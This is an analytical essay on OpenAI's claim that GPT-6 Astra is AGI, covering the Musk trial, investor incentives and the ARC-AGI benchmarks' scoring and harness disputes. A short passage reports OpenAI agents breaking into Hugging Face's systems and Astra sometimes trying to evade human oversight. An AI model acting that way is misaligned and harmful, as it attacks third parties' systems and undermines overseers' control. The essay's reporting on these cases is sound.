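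The central question in the 2026 federal trial was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, partly by violating its mission. Since the mission is about AGI, the term came up constantly, as The Information reported. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that this was not a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge agreed, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the ruling rested on a time limit, the trial did not settle what AGI is or whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. The University of Western Australia's commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* makes the same point about the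 mission. The verdict did, however, remove an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public.

### Money around the launch

OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had filed the week before at a valuation of $965 billion (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). By the Astra launch, the Financial Times put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and described the model as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, which relays that report, adds that the "AGI era" line came from an interested party when saying so was "worth money". That is plausible, because investors in a company like OpenAI are mostly paying for profits many years away, and they will pay more if they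 believe it has reached a new era first.

AGI may also have figured in a deal with Amazon, which agreed in February to invest $15 billion in OpenAI and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. The Information reported that the conditions could include a listing or the achievement of AGI. One milestone is blacked out in the public filing. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that there was no AGI condition. But a payment triggered by AGI would be consistent with his statement, which only rules out new deals that AGI would end. Amazon had paid the full amount before Astra came out, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports, so Brockman's remarks did not trigger the payment.

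Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in the same funding round, so Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived on Nvidia's chips served the company as both a chip seller and an OpenAI shareholder. If investors believe that more chips produced AGI, they have a reason to pay for more data centres.

OpenAI does not seem to have gained a lasting commercial benefit from the claim. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal target, according to reports collected by NTV. Its newer model, GPT-6.2, had attracted less interest than the company hoped. OpenAI had raised $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, although at a much higher valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it now plans to list in 2027. Anthropic, whose chief executive avoids the term AGI, had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market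 debut ever. Many other factors affect these figures, but Anthropic's listing shows that a laboratory can raise enormous sums without declaring AGI.

### What the claim can cost

Fifteen state attorneys general had already ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That order didn't depend on a claim about AGI, and neither do OpenAI's own safety rules. Hindustan Times explained that the company limited access to Astra's strongest hacking tools because the model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Still, a regulator who wants stricter rules can now quote OpenAI's president on how capable the system is, and its launch material on how the system sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

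A company preparing to sell shares also has to worry about misleading investors. American courts usually dismiss vague optimism as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, but they take false statements about specific facts much more seriously. An investor's lawyer could try to disprove "Astra meets our Charter's definition, and this study proves it", but would find very little to disprove in "Welcome to the AGI era". A personal opinion is also safer, if the speaker holds it and doesn't leave out facts that undercut it. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their claims about AGI vague, which makes the claims hard to test.

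Claiming AGI also exposes a company to ridicule. On the day of the launch, Siegler asked why, if AGI was here, his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport. He thought such proclamations would feed a growing backlash against AI and undercut the real achievement. The embarrassment would probably be worse if OpenAI had promised a specific ability by a specific date, because people could then point to the missed deadline.

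### Reasons to avoid the word

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" vague and overhyped. Altman has given a different reason for caution, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely.

Companies can also avoid the word out of self-interest. In a podcast quoted by The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, played down the idea of companies declaring that they have reached AGI. At the time, Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had made such a declaration. Altman and Pachocki have since set another goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when they get there. The Decoder objects that this lets OpenAI decide for itself what counts as success. That criticism is fair, although outsiders can at least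 watch a system do research.

### How much do incentives prove?

OpenAI profits from Brockman's claim, which makes his word weaker evidence but is no reason to think the claim less likely to be true. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Astra meets a particular definition of AGI. If Brockman would say "we're there" whether or not it was true, they should stay at 20%. If he would be twice as likely to say it when it was true as when it was false, they should move up to about 33%. The absence of a GDPval score from the launch post does count somewhat against the claim, because a company eager to impress investors would normally publish a good score on its own test of paid work.

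OpenAI never declared AGI while the Microsoft clause was in force, even though a successful declaration could have freed it from large obligations. This is only modest evidence that OpenAI doesn't declare AGI whenever it would profit from doing so, because the reported $100 billion condition and later the panel may have made success unlikely.

OpenAI's critics have interests too. Musk, who now runs a competing laboratory, argued that AGI had arrived when his lawsuit depended on that claim. Rivals lose customers if people believe OpenAI is ahead, and a researcher who has spent years arguing that current methods can't produce AGI has a reputation to protect. Excluding everyone with an interest in the answer would leave hardly anyone in the debate who understands the technology.

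A conflict of interest justifies asking for evidence that the interested party didn't produce. Just before noting what the declaration was worth, The Next Web conceded that Brockman "may well be right" and pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation ran and scored. OpenAI still chose which outside results to feature in its launch post.

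## What do the ARC-AGI tests measure?

ARC-AGI-3, the test that The Next Web cited in Brockman's favour, is the third in a series that began with a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. All three tests use puzzles that require no specialist knowledge, and each was very hard for AI when it came out. On the first two, a score is roughly the share of puzzles solved. But on ARC-AGI-3, a player can finish every level of every game and still score only 25%.

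### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were testing the wrong thing when they matched programs against people at board games or video games. We can infer that someone who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some more general ability to learn it. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have written in the strategy by hand or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like in these ways.

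He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under his proposal, if two systems reach the same standard on the same new tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. A system also gets more credit for tasks unlike any it has seen before.

To compare people and machines fairly on this measure, both need to start from similar knowledge. This is hard because people can't forget what they know and a modern language model has been trained on much of the internet. Chollet therefore built puzzles that draw only on what everyone knows, which psychologists call core knowledge. It includes simple counting and the ideas that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) notes that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. AI researchers call the knowledge that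 a person or model brings to a test a "prior", hence the phrase "core knowledge priors". The match is still imperfect, since an adult has spent decades seeing and handling objects and a model trained mostly on text has not.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

Chollet published his first set of puzzles with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

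Suppose the first grid in every pair contains several green outlines on a black background, and in the second, some of the outlines are filled with yellow. In the first pair, only the largest outline is filled, so the rule might be "fill the largest shape". The second pair rules that out, because two small outlines are filled while a large one with a gap in its side stays black inside. The rule that fits every pair is to fill each outline that has no gap. To find it, a solver needs little more than the ideas of an object and an inside. The next puzzle will have a different rule, so remembering this one won't help much.

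People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third test. In an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, participants averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports. ARC Prize prefers to cite another result from the same data, that at least one of the ten or so people assigned to each evaluation puzzle solved it in 99% of cases. Both figures are correct, but the 99% measures whether anyone in a group of about ten can solve a puzzle, not how well a typical person does. ARC Prize's later claims about human performance depend on the same distinction.

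AI made slow progress on ARC-AGI for five years. The winning program in a 2020 contest with 913 teams scored about 20% on a private set of puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, had reached only 5% by 2024. Researchers in the 2024 ARC Prize competition reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's own examples.

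In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test, which used 100 semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish but does show to commercial models. With about 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560. A person would do one for about $5. ARC Prize still called the result a genuine breakthrough, because making earlier models larger had barely raised their scores.

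OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles to show solvers the kind of knowledge they will need, so training on them was legitimate. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody could tell how much it contributed to the score. That matters because the test is meant to measure how well a system learns from a few examples, and most people would take it without having seen such puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which Cowen called AGI, was different from the one ARC Prize had tested.

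### ARC-AGI-2, and how developers can buy a score

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version keeps the coloured grids but has harder rules. A solver might have to apply several rules in order, or work out that a small shape in one corner is a symbol for what to do elsewhere. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles in person on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct answer, and spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each attempt. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two tries.

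*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while o3 on a medium setting scored about 3% in spring 2025. ARC Prize had predicted that o3's score might fall below 30%, but that prediction was for the preview version with heavy computing, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid its volunteers for a correct answer. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, scored above 90% on both grid tests.

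ARC Prize does not think all of this was learning in Chollet's sense. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize staff noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. ARC puzzles use those color codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the test. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC data.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could go much further by having a model invent thousands of similar puzzles and solve them, checking the answers by computer, and training the next model on the successful reasoning. The process can scale to millions of puzzles, which would leave few in the real test that were new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, whether by accident or on purpose. If so, models gained skill at the test through mass practice, which Chollet had designed it to resist.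 But the colour codes are weaker evidence than ARC Prize suggests. They show that the model had seen ARC puzzles, which have been on the web since 2019, but not how much the exposure raised its score.

A correct answer also does not show what the model learned from the examples. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

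### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

Published puzzles were bound to end up in training data, and a static puzzle includes all the relevant information from the start. For the third test, released in March 2026, ARC Prize hired developers to make 135 small video games. It published 25, reserved 55 for testing commercial models and kept 55 for its own competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less.

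A game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The developers also left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as a green light for "go".

In one public game, cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, notice the small picture in the corner, guess that the aim is to copy it, and plan the turns and dips needed. ARC Prize calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found out what both keys did within six moves but never connected them to the picture, and scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives this as an example of the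 most common failure, in which a model works out an action's effect but not its purpose.

Each game has at least six levels, which get harder by combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The first is a tutorial, and a player can sometimes pass it by luck or with a false idea of the rules. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required it to push shapes into position, and it never recovered. A test with only one level would have counted this run as a success.

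ARC Prize tested the games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, for pay similar to that in the ARC-AGI-2 study. About ten people tried each game. They had never seen it before and got one attempt of at most 30 minutes. Half of all attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for the final test only if at least two people finished every level, and sent the rest back to the developers.

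### How the scoring works

ARC Prize wanted to reward understanding over trial and error. In a small contest it ran in 2025 with early versions of the games, the two best programs had tried as many moves as possible to find a winning combination. ARC-AGI-3 therefore bases its score on the number of moves a model makes in the game. The model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

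For each level, let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the AI took. If the AI finishes the level, its level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and if it does not, S is zero. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow a level score of 132%. But its text and ARC Prize's online documentation both give the maximum as 115%, so the cap must apply after squaring.

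If a game has *n* levels and the AI finishes the first *k* of them, its game score is

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The second expression is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The first expression is a ceiling, so a model can't make up for levels it never finished by playing the early ones very efficiently. The final score is the plain average of E over all the games.

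Squaring makes the level score fall quickly as the number of actions rises. With a human baseline of 10 actions:

| Actions the AI takes | Level score |
|---|---|
| 9 | 115% (the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The case in the last row comes from ARC Prize's explanation, but it can't occur in an official run. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after 50 actions here, five times the baseline, and gives the level a score of zero.

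In a game with five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, a model might finish the first three in 10, 14 and 20 actions and get stuck on the fourth. Its weighted sum would be 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.25, or about 2.77. Dividing by 15, the sum of all five weights, gives a score of about 18%. If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 40%.

The final score therefore differs from the share of games solved. A model that finished every game with twice the baseline number of actions would get 25%, and so would a model that matched the baseline on a quarter of the games and completed no levels in the rest. A model that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels in every game would score 67% without finishing any. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto took GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten. The score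 alone can't establish that, because a model could also get about 7.8% by finishing every game with roughly 36 actions for every 10 in the baseline.

### Which human sets the baseline?

Accounts of ARC-AGI-3 disagree about how it is scored because ARC Prize changed the scoring rule three weeks after launch. In the March version, the baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes that version, as do many critics. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median player on April 14, 2026, and the cap on a level score rose from 100% to 115%.

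The "median player" here is the median among people who finished the level. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the odd phrase "upper-median best", but *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a different way of running the test, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* both describe the rule this way. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two.

If four people finish a level in 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions, the baseline would have been 12 under the March rules and is 15 under the current ones. An AI that needs 15 actions would have scored 64% for the level in March and would score 100% now.

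ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. First, in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make the best route unreachable, and a very strict baseline lowered players' scores for it. Second, under the old cap, a person who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. Its summary of the new rule says that an AI with 100% has matched the baseline on every level. This is slightly wrong, because the higher cap now lets a strong level offset a weak one. In a five-level game, a model could use five times the baseline on level 1 and still score 100% if it comfortably beat the baseline on the other four.

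Scores from before and after April 14 are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize estimated that the new rules added about half a percentage point, a large change for models that were all scoring below 1%. It also changed 15 of the 25 public games that day, so early results on those games differ from later ones in more than the scoring formula. The rule change matters less for the trend since then, because the large gains all came under the new rules. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.50% as revised in April. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. Astra's two September scores were calculated under the same rules and differ because of the harness.

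### What would an ordinary person score?

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but the average human scores about half that under its scoring formula. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published in July 2026, estimates from ARC Prize's game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a motive to publish a low figure, since it was complaining at the time about how ARC Prize tested its models, but the records are public. Its estimate is also consistent with an earlier forum post, *momom2's Shortform*, which put the average between 40% and 80% based on values read off ARC Prize's graphs.

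ARC Prize's own table of results also makes a figure of this size plausible. It lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. Scores in most plays were therefore capped because the game was left unfinished. A player who misses only the last level can score at most 71% in a six-level game and 82% in a ten-level game, so the average could not have reached 90% however efficiently everyone played. Alberto's statement that humans "reliably score >90%" must therefore be wrong for ordinary testers.

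The average is probably lower on the hidden games, which are used for the official AI scores and are harder for people too. The 48% also doesn't measure how people might do with more practice or motivation, since they had one try and often gave up within minutes.

When ARC Prize compared "100%" for humans with "below 1%" for AI at launch, it was comparing two different measurements, as The Decoder pointed out at the time. The human figure measures whether at least two people in a group of about ten finished each game, while the AI figure measures how efficiently a single model played. The human figure was also bound to be 100%, because ARC Prize had tried out 414 candidate games and kept only those that at least two people had finished. A fairer comparison would have been 48% against less than 1%, which is still a very large gap.

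### Other disputes about the method

momom2 went further and called the launch comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. ARC Prize has kept its claim that humans can solve every game but says plainly that it rests on "a small uncontrolled panel" of around ten people per game. The accusation seems too strong, given that ARC Prize published its formula and its selection rule, but anyone who read only the headline figures would have been misled.

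momom2 also objected that squaring punishes below-human play "for no reason". ARC Prize's reason is that, without squaring, a player who took twice as many actions as the baseline would still get half marks, and the test would separate good play from clumsy play less well. The cost is that squaring hides early progress. A model that cuts its actions from 40 to 20 against a baseline of 10 gains 19 points, and if it then gets down to 10 it gains another 75.

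Squaring might therefore have made recent progress look more sudden than it was. Opus 5 quadrupled the record, as a model would if it finished the same levels as GPT-5.6 Sol in half the actions. However, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish games, but found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If that is right, most of the gain came from understanding more games, and squaring made less difference than its critics fear.

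The baseline can also be unreliable. If only two people finished a game, ARC Prize uses the slower one as its standard for the final level, which counts most toward the game's score. One careless player could therefore make that level much easier for an AI to pass. These errors should partly cancel out over 55 games, so they affect a single game's score more than the total.

It is unclear whether the games test reasoning or eyesight. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can read the grids well enough, citing a variant of one game in which Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97% after researchers at Duke University added software with a suitable strategy. *DiG-bench* (2026), however, rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible to the original. On those versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than AI, so part of the human advantage may have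 come from being good with pictures. This result is at most suggestive, because five games are not many and some of the puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly.

The problem that undermined the grid tests may also return. ARC Prize wants to base its official scores on models that nobody has specially prepared for the games, but it accesses commercial models over the internet and cannot inspect their training data. A company could generate a million small puzzle games that come without instructions and train its model on them. Making the hidden games unlike the public ones limits how much this would help, but ARC Prize still couldn't tell whether a company had done it.

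### Would a high score prove AGI?

ARC Prize has repeatedly said that a high score on its tests does not prove that a system is AGI. When o3 did well in December 2024, it wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" and noted that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. A month after launching ARC-AGI-2, it said its benchmarks highlight the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written while the games were in development, said that ARC-AGI-3 would point towards AGI and identify what was still missing. ARC Prize recalls warning at the March launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and in September it applied this warning to Astra.

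It has been more willing to treat low scores as proof that AGI has not arrived. "We do not yet have AGI," it wrote when it released the human results in April. "This dataset is the receipt." This is consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. But the argument depends on how low the score is. In April the best models scored below 1%, far behind almost anyone who made an effort. A model that scored 40% would have been close to the average tester, and a critic who denied it general intelligence on that basis would have to deny it to many people too.

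A high score does not prove that a system is AGI, mainly because the games are much simpler than the world. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, while ARC-AGI-3 samples small, self-contained games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. A system that learns these games faster than people do has passed a real test of learning, but little of what is involved in running a business or raising a child has a definite way to win.

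In the o3 post, ARC Prize wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. By that standard, what ARC Prize builds next is as informative as any score on ARC-AGI-3. It said in September that it was considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations, neither of which most people would find easy. ARC Prize has not said that it has run out of easy tasks that defeat AI, and it may yet find more. But if ordinary people would also fail its next test, that would count in favour of Brockman's claim by ARC Prize's earlier standard.

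## Why did GPT-6 Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

ARC Prize tested Astra on the same hidden games in two harnesses, which differed in how much the model could remember from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, while OpenAI gave only the higher one in its launch post. The two organisations had disagreed in July about how to run the test on an older model.

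### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff looked through Sol's attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

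The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each of the 4,096 squares in a frame takes up one character, that limit allows about 42 frames, but some games run for hundreds.

OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with two settings changed. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

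OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model, and its before-and-after scores reflect both settings together, so we can't tell from them how much each one helped. The 38.3% also isn't comparable with official scores, which come from the hidden games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compared it with Opus 5's verified score of 30.2%, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). With the harness unchanged, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so the public games were probably easier for it. ARC Prize's paper on the test describes the hidden games as harder, but its testing policy describes the public ones as harder.

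Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder reported that he ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered it fair to use general settings that were available to all of a company's customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he could accept this if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. By the time Astra launched, ARC Prize was testing OpenAI's model both ways.

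### What each harness keeps between moves

In the Standard harness, the software starts each turn by showing the model the game and the notes it has kept. The model reasons privately, then replies. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*, the documentation for the test software, the reply can be ordinary text as long as it names an available action. The harness carries out that action and passes the model's visible notes, but not its private reasoning, to the next turn.

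Suppose on move 12 the model pulls a lever and a door opens. It considers three explanations, rules out two, and concludes that the lever works only while the character is carrying a key. If it writes down only "lever opens door", it will have lost the part about the key by move 13. When the lever does nothing on a later level, the model may reconsider explanations it already ruled out.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra can still use its reasoning from move 12 on move 13 and afterwards. When the conversation grows too long, OpenAI's software compacts it into a summary. The summary can also leave out the key, but Astra doesn't have to select on every turn what to keep for later. ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning "opaque" because outsiders can't read it, so ARC Prize can see that the adapter helps but not exactly what information Astra retains.

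Astra did much better than Sol in the Standard harness, and its notes may be part of the reason. ARC Prize found them more precise and compact than other models' notes. Astra made up its own shorthand as it played. In a game called s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

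### The results at six levels of effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
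| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. The second score is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Astra does little private reasoning at the "none" setting, so the adapter has little of it to preserve. Most of the gain may therefore have come from keeping a fuller record of the game, but this is a guess because ARC Prize did not test the adapter's features separately.

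The 99.9% is the best of six adapter scores that average about 98.3%. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so a difference of one or two points between rows may be due to chance. The Standard scores vary more, with "none" scoring twice as high as "low". Still, every adapter score is at least 34 points above every Standard score, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

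In both harnesses, the run at maximum effort cost the least, presumably because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves, and each move costs money. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) and finished about 3.66 times faster with the adapter. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses.

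All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a run on the hidden games, and Astra's cheapest cost $17,332. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that testing Claude Opus 4.8, the record holder in June, cost about $10,000. If the limit ended some earlier models' runs before they had finished, comparisons with those models slightly overstate Astra's advantage.

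ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the number taken by the median person who finished each level. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, and ARC Prize gave no equivalent for the Standard harness. In OpenAI's launch post, Kamradt commented on human parity without saying which harness the comment applied to.

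### How 99.9% came to be compared with 7.8%

A table in OpenAI's launch post lists Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, next to Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. A footnote says that OpenAI ran Astra with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but gives no score for Sol with the same settings.

Many reports repeated Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% without the footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage did so, and that its follow-up article on the AGI claim described human parity on the same basis. It recommends comparing 62.7% with 7.8%, since both are from the Standard harness. This is the right correction, and it makes Astra's score about eight times Sol's instead of nearly thirteen times.

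Comparing the two models in the adapter would also be fair, but ARC Prize has not published an adapter score for Sol. On launch day, the Hacker News commenter intenex quoted a line from OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" in the harness used for Astra. If that is right, Astra scored a little over three times as much as Sol there. Its lead would be about 70 percentage points in the adapter, compared with about 55 in the Standard harness, although the ratio between the scores would be smaller in the adapter. By either measure, Astra is a large improvement on Sol, which was less than three months old.

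### Which score is fairer?

intenex thought the original harness was "definitely unreasonably handicapped". There is a good case for that view. ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning in the same way. It also turns on both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. A test without them therefore measures Astra under conditions that most of its users will never encounter.

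ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. It also wants to test every company's model through the same interface, because otherwise differences in scores might come from differences in software. It had another reason to keep the harness simple when it launched the test. Duke University researchers had built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported. The researchers had supplied much of the intelligence themselves. This is a strong objection to harnesses built for particular games, but it applies only weakly to the adapter, which contains no strategy for any game.

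Neither setup quite matches the conditions for the human testers. They could use their memories but had no scratch pad, whereas a model in the Standard harness has a scratch pad but can't retain its reasoning.

The adapter score seems the better guide to whether Astra is AGI. Claims about AGI usually concern what a system can do in use, and Brockman had already told Stratechery that he didn't care where a system keeps its memory. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. This is true for developers who rent the bare model, but people who pay for ChatGPT get the memory features with it. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies. It also points to a real weakness. Astra's notes were good but apparently not good enough, whereas an intelligent person who kept losing their train of thought would learn to write down nearly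 everything that mattered.

Reports also disagree about who can use the adapter. The Next Web correctly writes that it uses documented features that any developer can call. OpenAI had told developers in July how to turn on both settings, and ARC Prize has published its testing code for both harnesses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and "inaccessible to rival developers", which is accurate only in the sense that Anthropic can't run Claude through OpenAI's memory features. Anthropic can build its own, however, and Google's Gemini has since been tested with a provider adapter too.

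### Nvidia's harness for Claude Opus 5

Other companies have raised an older model's score even further by changing the software around it. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a system it first used to speed up programs that run on its chips. AVO stores what the model has learned in a persistent memory. A supervisor component checks for signs that the model is repeating itself without making progress, and can suggest another approach. With AVO, Opus 5 finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions and scored 100%.

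Opus 5's 30.2% is from the hidden games, while NVIDIA's 100% is from the public ones, which anyone can study while building a harness. The Next Web combines the two scores when it writes that NVIDIA took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, since it also used another reasoning setting and a very different setup. It later edited its post to distinguish more clearly between the public and hidden games.

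AVO doesn't fall clearly on either side of Chollet's line. Nvidia built the agent for engineering work, but borrowed parts of its connection to the games from VISTA, a system researchers had designed for ARC-AGI-3. VISTA had already finished the same 183 levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports another near-perfect, self-measured score with Opus 5.

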